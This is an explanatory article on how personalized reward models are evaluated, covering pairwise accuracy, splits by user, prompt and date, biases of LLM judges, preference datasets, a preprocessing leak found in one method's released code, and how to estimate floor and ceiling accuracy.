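# Evaluating personalized reward models: splitting data by user, and testing language models as judges of what a user prefers

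## What a personalized reward model predicts and how it is scored

A personalized reward model predicts which of two answers a particular person will prefer. It is a variant of the reward model, which developers use to train chatbots. The large language model (LLM) behind a chatbot can produce many different answers to one prompt. Developers want the answers that people like, but asking people about every answer would cost too much. They instead collect a limited number of human choices, train a reward model to imitate those choices, and then adjust the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. An ordinary reward model is trained on everyone's choices pooled together and gives each answer a single score, while a personalized reward model can score the same answer differently for different users.

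### Two users, one pair of answers

Suppose Ana and Ben each ask a chatbot how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and both see the same two answers. Answer A is one sentence long. Answer B has six steps and explains why hot water sets the stain. Ana picks A and Ben picks B. Each choice produces a preference pair, which is two answers to one prompt with a record of which one the user preferred.

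A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a number, $r(x,y)$. To get from two such numbers to a prediction, most researchers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers A to B, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of two points 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as minimizing the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ summed over all pairs, where $y^+$ is the answer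 the person chose and $y^-$ the one they rejected.

A global reward model scores each answer the same for Ana and Ben. If it scores A two points higher than the other answer, it gives Ana's choice a probability of 88% and Ben's 12%. Their losses are 0.13 and 2.13, or 2.25 together. If it scores the answers equally, each loss is 0.69 and the total is 1.39, the lowest a global model can reach. Training therefore moves the model toward equal scores, which give each choice a probability of 50%. Any other scores predict one person's choice correctly and the other's wrongly, so a global model cannot exceed 50% accuracy on this pair, however much data it has. A personalized model can score A two points higher for Ana and two points lower for Ben, which reduces the total loss to 0.25.

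Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, make the same point with a population in which 51% prefer one answer and 49% the other. Always giving the majority's answer leaves 49% of people unhappy every time, while mixing the answers in proportion leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. They then treat the choice as a game in which a player picks an answer either before or after learning who the user is. If half the users pick A 90% of the time and the other half pick it 20% of the time, a player who doesn't know the user does best by always choosing A, which pleases the user 55% of the time. A player who knows the user gives A to the first half and B to the second, which pleases the user 85% of the time.

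That gain depends entirely on disagreement between users. If everyone wanted the same answer, knowing the user would add nothing, and Barreto and colleagues show that the more flexible model may then need more training data to do equally well. The gain is large when disagreement is strong by design. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, simulated 60 users. For 37% of the distinct answer pairs, one user preferred A and another preferred B. A single shared scoring rule predicted 52% of held-out choices, while rules fitted to each user predicted 91%. How much real people disagree in ways a model can learn is a separate empirical question.

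### How the model is given the user

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods by whether they put information about the user into the model's input or into parameters that belong to that user alone. Four designs recur in the literature.

The first uses a learned vector, a list of numbers that stands for the user. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), one network, the encoder, turns the pairs a user has already judged into such a vector, and a second network uses the vector to score each answer. The Bradley–Terry formula stays the same except that $r(x,y)$ becomes $r(x,y,z)$, where $z$ is the user's vector. The paper also notes that because choices reveal only score differences, the learned scores can end up on very different scales for different users. A more recent version, *Swap-guided Preference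 Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), gives the vector more weight when it carries a strong signal of what the user likes and less when the signal is uncertain.

Another design has all users share a few reward functions and gives each user their own weights on them. With two functions, one for brevity and one for detail, answer A might score 2 on brevity and 0 on detail, and answer B the reverse. If Ana's weights are 0.9 and 0.1, she values A at 1.8 and B at 0.2, and the formula gives her an 83% chance of choosing A. Ben, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, has a 77% chance of choosing B. The real functions are learned in training and have no such labels. For a new user, Bose and colleagues freeze the shared functions and fit only the weights, which takes far less data than training a model from scratch. Their weights cannot be negative, so with only one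 shared function, no user can dislike what another likes. In that case, Eldagla and colleagues found that the non-negative version predicted at chance (51%) on their artificial population, while a version that allows negative weights reached 89%.

*PAL* (2024) learns a small number of prototypes, which represent typical users as points in a space where answers also have positions. Each user's point is a weighted mix of the prototypes, and an answer scores higher the closer it is to that point. A user whose weight is all on one prototype belongs to that prototype's group.

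The last design describes the user in words. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, have a language model guess why a user made each past choice. They discard guesses that led to the wrong prediction and keep the set that best predicts other choices by the same user. The language model then uses this set to write a persona, a short text describing the user. Ana's persona might mention that she likes quick, practical answers. The persona goes into the prompt, along with a few of the user's past choices as examples. One advantage is that a person can read the persona and see whether it is wrong.

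Cai and colleagues argue that both of their broad groups perform poorly when a user has supplied only a few choices. A model that receives the user as input is only as good as that input, and parameters fitted to a few choices tend to overfit them. Cai and colleagues have an interest in stressing this difficulty because they propose a remedy, a shared set of starting weights trained to be quick to adjust, but the difficulty does affect all four designs.

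### Context set, target set and pairwise accuracy

Researchers can't observe Ana's true score for an answer, only her choices between answers, so they have to build the test from those choices. Ryan and colleagues divide them into two sets. The context set holds the pairs from which the model may learn about Ana, often only 5 to 15. The target set holds other pairs from Ana, which they use to score the model. Cai and colleagues call these the "support set" and the "query set".

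Pairwise accuracy is the share of target pairs on which the model picks the answer that the user picked. For a user $u$ with target set $T_u$ and a model $\hat r_u$ adapted to that user's context set,

$$\text{Accuracy}_u = \frac{1}{|T_u|} \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\, \in\, T_u} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat r_u(x,y^+) > \hat r_u(x,y^-)\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the chosen answer has the higher score and 0 otherwise. If Ana has judged 20 pairs, the model might learn from ten and be tested on the other ten. If it predicts seven of those correctly, its accuracy is 70%. Random guessing would get 50% on average. Accuracy doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so a correct prediction made with 51% confidence counts as much as one made with 99%.

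Keeping the two sets apart is essential because a model with enough free parameters can memorize choices without learning anything about taste. When Eldagla and colleagues reran the *LoRe* method on real annotators' choices, its accuracy was 99.5% on the pairs it had trained on and 61% on new pairs. Evaluations also distinguish seen users, whose data helped train the shared parts of the model, from unseen users, whose data did not.

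The formula is also limited to scoring a model on answers that the user has already judged. When a personalized chatbot writes a new answer, the dataset contains no judgment of it, and Bose and colleagues point out that researchers usually cannot go back to the people in the dataset to ask. Many researchers use another language model to judge the answer instead.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to choose between answers or to score them. It becomes a personalized judge when the prompt includes a description or a history of Ana and asks what she would prefer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of LLM judges without personalization. It found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human verdicts more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.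 This result supports using LLM judges to rank chatbots. It is less reassuring for personalized judges, because the remaining cases include those where people differ, and a personalized model is meant to predict some of those differences.

The same study described three biases, one of which is position bias. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then had a judge compare the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, did so in only 24%, mostly because it kept choosing whichever answer came first. The study's remedy, still in use, is to get a verdict in each order and call the result a tie if the two conflict.

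Newer judges still show position bias when the two answers differ. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, found a lean towards the first answer for every criterion and language it covered. In English, the judges kept choosing whichever answer came first in 19% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 2%. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured five more recent models and found a position bias of at most 0.04, on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means that the judge always picks the first answer. That result doesn't show an improvement, because each pair consisted of two identical answers, and the 2023 judges had also called identical answers a tie every time.

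A judge that favors longer answers will seem to predict Ben's preferences well and Ana's badly, even if it has no information about either of them. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by adding reworded copies of their lists. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 only 9%. Recent judges also vary in their length bias. Soumik subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter answer from the share for the longer one, and got +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, roughly zero for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.

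The third bias is a judge's preference for its own writing. The early evidence for it was weak. Compared with human voters, GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one, but GPT-3.5 did not favor its own, and Zheng and colleagues drew no conclusion. Part of the difficulty is that a model may rank its own answers highly because they are good. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, accounts for this by comparing the ranks that different judges give the same answer, after subtracting the effect of position.

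Formatting may be a bigger problem than any of the three. Soumik showed judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the markup that produces headings and bullet points. Four of the five judges strongly preferred the markdown, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for the human annotators, of whom there were only two.

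### Datasets that record who chose what

Testing a personalized model on real people requires several choices from the same person and a label that links them. Three public sources provide such data, in quite different amounts.

| | Chatbot Arena (to January 2024) | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90,051 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Size | 243,329 conversations | 8,011 conversations | 233,319 comparisons |
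| Conversations per person | 2.7 (mean) | 6 (median) | 26 (median) |
| People per prompt | normally 1 | 1 | 10 or more for 2,582 prompts |

Chatbot Arena is a free public website where anyone can compare chatbots. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe how a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or presses "tie" or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) adds that the platform chooses the models and reveals their names only after the vote. The site had gathered over 3 million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Its operators use the votes to rank models, so they apply the Bradley–Terry formula to whole models rather than single answers. The drawback for personalization is that each visitor provides little data. The release that Ryan and colleagues used has 33,000 conversations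 from 13,383 people, about two and a half each.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited paid, English-speaking participants, born in 75 countries, through the online platform Prolific. Each participant first filled in a survey about their background and values and wrote, in their own words, how an AI should behave. The participants then held conversations with 21 models. Some conversations could be on any topic, while others were about the participant's values or a controversial subject. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The best-rated model supplied two answers at every later turn. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), which builds on this dataset, few other datasets have what personalized learning needs.

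Researchers have to convert these ratings into pairs. Ryan and colleagues, who built their benchmark PersonalRewardBench from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, took every possible pair within a turn and dropped those with ratings less than 10% apart. To stop length from swaying the ratings, Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, so Ana and Ben's disagreement could hardly show up in PRISM.

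Community Alignment is the only one of the three built so that many people judge the same answers. To build it, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025) hired annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling company. At each turn, an annotator chose the best of four answers to either a prompt the researchers had set or the annotator's own. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The 15,000 participants that Eldagla and colleagues attribute to the study come from a separate survey in the same paper.

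The survey showed that when a model writes four answers independently, they tend to express the same values. In 60% to 80% of cases, none of the four leaned towards traditional values, or towards those that put security first. People cannot show a preference for an answer they are not offered, so for Community Alignment Zhang and colleagues instructed a model to write the answers together and to make them ones "that represent diverse values". The overlap between annotators matters just as much. In Chatbot Arena and PRISM, people who seem to have different tastes have also asked different questions, so it is hard to separate the effect of taste from that of the question. With the 2,582 shared prompts, a researcher can compare different annotators' choices from the same set of answers.

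## How to hold out users, prompts and pairs

Researchers can hold out single pairs, whole prompts, whole conversations, everything from certain users, or everything after a certain date. The same model can score very differently under these splits, because the training and test sets share different information in each one.

### Five ways to split one small dataset

An example dataset has six users: Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev, Elif and Femi. Each has one conversation with a chatbot in March and one in June, and each conversation has two prompts. For every prompt, the user ranks three answers, and the conversation continues from the answer they ranked first. All six open their March conversation with the same question about a wine stain and see the same three answers. The other prompts are their own. A ranking of three answers yields three pairs, so each user contributes 12 pairs and the dataset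 has 72.

| Unit held out | Example of a test set | What leaks from test to training | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | One pair from each ranking (24 pairs) | The same answers, in other pairs | Completing a ranking the model has partly seen |
| Prompt | One prompt from each user (18 pairs) | The rest of the conversation | Predicting a known user's choice on a new prompt, perhaps in a familiar conversation |
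| Conversation | One conversation from each user (36 pairs) | Other users' verdicts on the wine-stain answers | Predicting a known user's choices in a new conversation |
| User | Elif and Femi (24 pairs) | Other users' verdicts on the wine-stain answers | Predicting a new user's choices, given a few of their others |
| Date | All June conversations (36 pairs) | Nothing from the future, though the users are the same | Predicting known users' later choices |

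Splitting by prompt can leak test answers into training, because a model usually receives a prompt together with the conversation so far. If Ana's second March prompt is in training and her first is in the test set, the training text includes the answer she ranked first on the test item. On Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues held out whole turns, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. This keeps all the answers to a prompt together, but two turns of one conversation can still end up in different sets.

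Holding out users alone doesn't solve the problem with the wine-stain question. If Ana, Carla and Dev all rank the same answer last, a model can predict that Elif will too, without any information about her. Holding out shared prompts as well as users fixes this.

A split by date comes closest to real use, since a deployed model can learn only from past choices. The cut-off should be the same calendar date for everyone. If a researcher instead holds out each person's last conversation, one user's training data may be more recent than another's test data.

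### Pairs from one ranking are not independent

If Ana ranks A above B and B above C, she must also rank A above C, so some pairs can be inferred from others. Three independent yes-or-no choices could come out in eight ways, but only six of those are rankings. The other two are cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

This alone can raise a score well above chance. Suppose a researcher holds out one random pair from each ranking of A over B over C, and the model memorizes its training pairs but learns nothing about taste. A third of the time, the held-out pair is A and C. The model has learned to score A above B and B above C, so it correctly scores A above C. Otherwise, the two training pairs don't determine the order of the held-out pair, and the model has to guess. Its expected accuracy is (1 + ½ + ½)/3, or 67%.

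The problem is worse when annotators pick a single favorite. A Community Alignment annotator chooses the best of four answers, which yields three pairs with the same winner. A model trained on two of them has already raised the winner's score, so it will get the third right. An untrained baseline doesn't get this advantage, as Eldagla and colleagues point out, so splitting by pair also exaggerates how much training helps.

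They avoid the problem in their artificial dataset by holding out whole prompts along with all their answers. Another option is to keep only one pair per prompt. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) take the highest- and lowest-rated answers from each PRISM interaction and ignore the rest. That discards the closer comparisons, which probably makes the test easier.

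Even with a clean split, three pairs from one ranking are weaker evidence than three pairs from separate prompts, because one mistake can affect several pairs. If a user ranks response C last of three and the model ranks it first, the model gets both of C's pairs wrong.

### Whole users and balanced parts

A user-stratified split puts all of each user's data in training, validation or test, so the shared model never trains on a test user. It also gives the three parts a similar mix of users with much data and users with little. A split can have either property without the other.

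In the small dataset everyone has 12 pairs, so any choice of test users is balanced. This would change if Ana, Ben and Carla had 200 pairs each and the other three had 10 each. If a researcher then drew two test users at random, there would be a 20% chance that both had 200 pairs and a 20% chance that both had 10. A method that needs a lot of data to adapt would look good in the first case and bad in the second. Drawing one test user from each group avoids this problem.

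A similar imbalance can arise within the test set. If the researcher holds out a fifth of each user's pairs, Ana supplies 40 test pairs and Femi two, so Ana counts twenty times as much in a pooled score. *Where Do We Go From Here?* (2022), a set of guidelines for testing recommender systems, warns about this effect and advises holding out the same number of items from every user, preferably one. One pair is very little evidence of what any individual prefers, so the advice suits datasets with many users better than those with a few dozen.

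Researchers also shape the test by choosing which users to include. Bose and colleagues dropped PRISM participants with fewer than six dialogues. In a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, they dropped annotators with fewer than 50 judgments, which left 40 people. For Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues required each user to have at least 50 usable pairs in English. Such filters are hard to avoid, but the resulting scores come from active users and may not hold for people who rarely use chatbots.

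### The protocol, step by step

For a model that will serve new users, the full procedure on the small dataset would be as follows.

1. **Divide the users.** Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev go into training, Elif into validation and Femi into test.
2. **Divide each user's conversations.** For Elif and Femi, March becomes the context set and June the target set. This also keeps the wine-stain question out of both target sets.
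3. **Train.** The shared parts of the model learn from the four training users.
4. **Tune.** For each candidate setting, such as the learning rate or the number of shared reward functions, the researcher adapts the model to Elif's context set and scores it on her target set. The best setting wins.
5. **Adapt.** The researcher freezes the shared parts and fits only the user-specific part to Femi's context set.
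6. **Score.** The model predicts Femi's choices in her target set. With more test users, the researcher repeats steps 5 and 6 for each and averages the results, then repeats the whole procedure with other random splits.

Bose and colleagues use four sets of data: training pairs from seen users, test pairs from seen users, a few context pairs from unseen users, and test pairs from unseen users. If everyone had answered every prompt, and a researcher held out a fifth of the users and a fifth of the prompts, the data would divide like this:

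| | Training prompts | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Seen users | 64%, for training | 16%, for the seen-user score |
| Unseen users | 16%, for context sets | 4%, for the unseen-user score |

The strictest score, for new users on new prompts, uses only 4% of the data. Bose and colleagues were able to make such a split for their simulated users, holding out 1,000 of 10,402 prompts and 1,000 of 2,000 users.

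Their four sets don't include separate validation users. These users matter because settings chosen for their test score will owe part of that score to luck. Eldagla and colleagues found that changing only the random starting values moved validation accuracy by about three percentage points, while neighboring settings differed by about a tenth of a point, so they started every tuning run from the same values.

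A gap between seen and unseen users is also hard to interpret because seen users often have more context. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the model had 45 context pairs for each seen simulated user and nine for each unseen one. For the Reddit summaries, it had 100 or 150 pairs for seen users and 50 for unseen ones. A lower score for unseen users could therefore come from the smaller context set rather than their absence from training. Giving both groups the same amount of context would separate the two causes. The same study comes close to this on PRISM, with about nine pairs for seen users and ten for unseen ones.

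Two studies can also report "unseen accuracy on PRISM" from different tests. Bose and colleagues' unseen users had an average of 3.9 context pairs, fewer than half as many as those in Lee and colleagues' study. Results for several context sizes are more informative than results for one. Lee and colleagues tested 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 pairs, and Eldagla and colleagues tested 5, 10, 25 and 50.

Some studies test only on users who appeared in the training data. Barreto and colleagues call this "intra-user generalisation", and they call prediction for anyone in the population "inter-user generalisation". They note that the paper on variational preference learning tested only intra-user generalisation, although the method, which encodes a user's past choices as a vector, can also handle new users.

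### Older versions of the same problem

Recommender researchers call a test on known users "weak generalization" and a test on new users "strong generalization", a distinction associated with Marlin's 2004 thesis on predicting ratings, *Collaborative Filtering*. *Collaborative Filtering and Multi-Label Classification with Matrix Factorization* (2019) describes both tests. For weak generalization, the researcher hides one rating from each user and trains the model on the rest. For strong generalization, the researcher removes a random group of users and trains the model on the others, then adapts it to all but one of each removed user's ratings and predicts the missing one.

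*Safe Collaborative Filtering* (2023) uses the strong version, with 80% of users for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The model is given 80% of each test user's history and scored on the other 20%. But according to *Where Do We Go From Here?*, the overwhelming majority of recommender systems are evaluated only with the weak test. One reason is that some methods can't be evaluated with the strong one. *Modeling Online Behavior in Recommender Systems* (2020) points out that a model that stores a representation for each user can't make recommendations for a user it wasn't trained on. Personalized reward models avoid this problem by using the adaptation step.

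A test of a reward model has to hold out prompts and answers as well as users. A recommender can fairly be tested on films that appear in its training data, because a film that a new user rates has usually been rated by thousands of others, and the recommender can use their ratings. But a chatbot writes new answers all the time, so other people's ratings of the same answer will rarely exist.

Medical researchers call splitting by measurement "record-wise" and splitting by person "subject-wise". *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) considers predictions from data such as smartphone and wearable-sensor recordings. If recordings of one patient are on both sides of the split, a model can learn to recognize the patient, for example by their gait, and repeat the diagnosis it saw in training. Accuracy is then very high in validation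 but falls sharply on new patients. The paper's general rule is that validation data should relate to the training data in the same way that data in clinical use will.

The same rule applies to personalized reward models. A company that wants to predict its existing customers' next choices should split by date, and one that expects new customers should split by user. Unlike a diagnostic model, whose test score is inflated if it recognizes the patient, a personalized model is supposed to use information about the person. Its score is inflated only if that information goes beyond what the context set contains.

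M. A. Little replied to Saeb and colleagues' paper in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, arguing that subject-wise validation leaves an important problem unsolved. Holding out people can reveal only what differs between people. This limit matters for the *LoRe* case below.

### Why more users help more than more pairs

Barreto and colleagues proved a bound on how far a model's average loss on a sample can be from its average loss in the whole population. The sample has $m$ raters, each of whom judges $n$ pairs. Let $\ell$ be the model's loss on one pair, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $H$ be a randomly drawn user. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

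$$|L_{\text{population}} - L_{\text{sample}}| \le \frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}[\mathbb{V}(\ell \mid H)] + \mathbb{V}(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid H])\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

The term $\mathbb{E}[\mathbb{V}(\ell \mid H)]$ is the variation from pair to pair within a typical user, and $\mathbb{V}(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid H])$ is the variation between users, some of whom are harder to predict than others. Collecting more pairs per user reduces only the first term's contribution, so the bound never reaches zero if the number of users is fixed. It does shrink to zero as the number of users grows, even if each judges a single pair.

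Some numbers show how lopsided this is. Assume a variance of 0.04 within users and 0.01 between users, and set $\delta$ to 5%.

| Raters | Pairs per rater | Total pairs | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.27 |
| 10 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.27 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.02 |

This version of the bound applies to a model that the researcher fixed before drawing the sample, so it suits a test set. Lee and colleagues' test on unseen annotators of Reddit summaries had 20 users with 1,146 pairs each. Under the same assumed variances, the bound for a test of that size is 0.15. For 643 users with four pairs each, it is 0.02, even though there are about a ninth as many pairs in total. The formula also assumes that each rater's pairs come from separately drawn prompts, so three pairs from one ranking shouldn't count as three independent pairs.

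A second version limits how much worse a model chosen by training can be than the best one available. It replaces $\ln(2/\delta)$ with $\ln(2|\mathcal{C}_\alpha|/\delta)$, where $|\mathcal{C}_\alpha|$ is roughly the number of meaningfully different models that training could have produced. That number is larger for a personalized model than for a global one, but the amount of data needed grows only with its logarithm.

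For a fixed budget, the bound is lowest when every pair comes from a different rater. Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be feasible. It also wouldn't work for a personalized test, because a user with one pair can't have both a context set and a target set. It is more practical to recruit many people and collect enough pairs from each for both sets. In the paper's experiments, accuracy on 500 held-out simulated users rose with the number of training raters, in line with the theory.

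### The *LoRe* fault

A good split keeps test data out of training, but it can't remove a clue that appears throughout the dataset. The released code for *LoRe*, the method in which users share a few reward functions but weight them differently, had such a clue.

In 2025 Bose and colleagues reported that *LoRe* predicted 71.0% of choices in PRISM for both seen and unseen users, while their global model predicted 62.5% overall. They split the users into 643 seen and 643 unseen, reserved half of each person's interactions for testing, and repeated the experiment 20 times with different random splits.

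Eldagla and colleagues later ran the public code to compare *LoRe* with their own method. They found that its preprocessing stored the chosen answer as plain text but the rejected answer as a list. When the code turned both into input for the model, the chosen answer stayed plain text, while the rejected one appeared as a Python list, with brackets and quotation marks, as in `['Blot the stain first.']`. A model could identify the rejected answer in every pair from the brackets alone.

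Held-out accuracy with this fault was about 98%. After Eldagla and colleagues formatted both answers the same way, it fell to about 59%, level with the pretrained global reward model on which *LoRe* builds. The fault had also caused all the shared reward functions to converge on detecting the formatting. Eldagla and colleagues also discarded 151 of 12,999 turns that had no rejected answer, where the original code had given the model an empty pair of brackets instead.

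The source of the published 71.0% is less clear. Eldagla and colleagues cite private correspondence in which the *LoRe* authors attribute the discrepancy to the preprocessing fault. But 71% matches neither 98% nor 59%, and a global model trained on the same faulty text should also have learned to use the brackets and scored higher than 62.5%. Perhaps the published experiments used a somewhat different version of the code. Other groups' results also point to a lower figure. Cai and colleagues got 63.0% for *LoRe* on PRISM and 64.4% for a global model. Lee and colleagues, who used a much smaller language model, got 60.0% and 60.1%.

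Splitting by user could not have caught the fault, because the brackets were in every user's data. A held-out test reveals patterns that hold in training but fail elsewhere. The rule "choose the answer without brackets" is right on every pair, so it would also be right on any held-out set, whether a researcher splits the pairs by user, prompt, conversation or date. A model that learned only this rule would be equally accurate on seen and unseen users, which could be mistaken for perfect generalization.

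The easiest check would have been to print a few pairs exactly as the model receives them and read them. Another check is to give a very simple classifier only surface features, such as counts of each punctuation mark, and see whether it can distinguish chosen from rejected answers. Length alone would not have been enough, because brackets and quotation marks add only a few characters. Researchers can also reformat an answer without changing its words and check that its score stays about the same.

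Comparing the result with simpler models also helps. A global model trained on the same files would also have scored close to 98%, showing that the accuracy didn't come from personalization. A user-swap test would have shown the same thing, because Ben's weights would have predicted Ana's choices as well as her own weights did. The pretrained reward model is another natural baseline, but a separate bug in the released code loaded part of an unrelated internal layer instead of that model's scoring layer.

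Random labels offer a further check if the researcher assigns them before preprocessing. If a coin toss decides which answer counts as "chosen", there is no preference to learn and accuracy should fall to 50%. The faulty code would still have scored about 98%, because it would have put brackets around whichever answer was not chosen. Randomizing the labels after preprocessing would hide the fault, because the brackets would no longer match the labels and accuracy would drop to 50%.

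## What the accuracy figure measures

A pairwise accuracy of 68% could be close to the best possible score on a dataset where users disagree and often change their minds, but a poor score on one where nearly everyone wants the same answers. To interpret the figure, a researcher needs to know how well a model could do without any information about the user, and how well a perfect model of the user could do.

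### The floor

The best a global model can do is predict the majority's choice. If a share $p_i$ of users prefers one of the answers in pair $i$, that prediction is right for a share $\max(p_i, 1-p_i)$ of them. Over $N$ pairs, the best possible global model scores

$$\text{Floor} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(p_i,\,1-p_i)$$

Suppose ten users judge four pairs and split 9:1, 8:2, 6:4 and 5:5. The best possible global model scores 90%, 80%, 60% and 50%, which averages 70% without any personalization. A personalized model has to beat 70%, rather than 50%, before its accuracy alone shows that it has learned anything about individuals. Real global models usually score below this maximum because they have to guess the majority's choice from the text. If a global model scores 64% and a personalized one 67%, the personalized model may just be better at guessing the majority's choice.

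A reward model can score high without any information about the user, even when a benchmark's pairs depend on that user's stated needs. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), reward models with no user profile scored 70% to 75%, because most people share many of the individual users' needs, such as a clear structure. A model that received the user's criteria scored 98% to 99%.

Estimating the floor requires several judges per pair. The share of judges who choose the more popular option overestimates the floor when the panel is small. If ten people choose by tossing a coin, the true floor is 50%, but the more popular option gets 62% of the votes on average. Predicting each person's choice from the majority of the other nine underestimates the floor instead. For a true 6:4 split, where the floor is 60%, the first method gives about 65% and the second about 55%.

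The bias is larger with three annotators. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can imitate individual annotators. Three people labeled each item "A", "B" or "neutral". The majority label matched an annotator's own label about 80% of the time when they judged which answer was less harmful, and 77% when they judged which was more helpful. But each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority. When there is a majority, three people choosing labels at random would match it 71% of the time.

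The floor also depends on whom the researcher asks. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared experts with crowd workers and found that the majority of each group chose opposite winners in about one in eleven comparisons.

### The ceiling

Even a perfect model of Ana will mispredict some of her choices if she doesn't always choose the same way. If she has a settled preference in every pair but picks the other answer with probability $e$, through carelessness or a passing mood, the best possible model predicts her settled preference and is right with probability $1-e$.

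Researchers can't observe $e$ directly, but they can ask Ana the same question twice. She repeats her choice if she follows her settled preference both times or departs from it both times, so her repeatability is

$$r = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad 1-e = \frac{1+\sqrt{2r-1}}{2}$$

If she repeats 82% of her choices, $e$ is 10% and the ceiling is 90%. The ceiling is higher than the repeatability because a repeat compares two choices that can both go astray, while the model's prediction is fixed. With this ceiling, the four pairs leave the following room for personalization:

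| Split between users | Best global model | Best personalized model | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:1 | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| 8:2 | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| 6:4 | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| 5:5 | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| Average | 70% | 90% | 20 points |

Personalization can't improve predictions for the 9:1 pair, because ten people who all prefer the same answer, but each pick the other one 10% of the time, will split 9:1 on average. Some disagreement in any dataset is random in this way, and information about users can't help predict it.

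The closest measurement of repeatability comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which people compared chatbot answers written with and without access to their stored personal information. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, which implies a ceiling of 80%. They chose the same answer again 74% of the time when they had first called it "much better" (a ceiling of 85%) and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better" (a ceiling of 71%). These figures are a little low because a change to "about the same" counted as a failure to repeat.

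With only 75 comparisons, treated as independent, the 95% interval for repeatability runs from 57% to 79%, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 69% to 88%. The formula also assumes the same $e$ for every pair, and it overestimates the ceiling when $e$ varies. If Ana is certain about half the pairs and tosses a coin on the rest, she repeats 75% of her choices. The formula then gives a ceiling of 85%, but the true ceiling is 75%. In general, the ceiling lies between the repeatability and the formula's result, so 68% repeatability implies a ceiling between 68% and 80%.

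A longer gap gives people time to change their minds for good reasons. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *DRACULA*, asked computer scientists which actions a research tool should take when writing a report for them, such as adding a section on datasets. Five months later, 18 of them chose again for four of their old queries. One no longer wanted an introductory definition because the report was now for their own use rather than for an audience. The users' new choices predicted their old ones with a score of 0.672 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives "selected" and "not selected" equal weight. OpenAI's GPT-5, working from each user's other past choices, scored 0.664. These scores don't carry over to reward models, because the users were choosing actions rather than answers. GPT-5 may also still have room to improve, even though it nearly matched the users, because a user's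 second choice is an imperfect predictor of the first.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found signs that people aren't firmly committed to such choices. Fifty participants picked the better of two AI answers and then explained their choice. On four trials each, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. This result doesn't measure repeatability, because someone who misses a swap might still make the same choice again.

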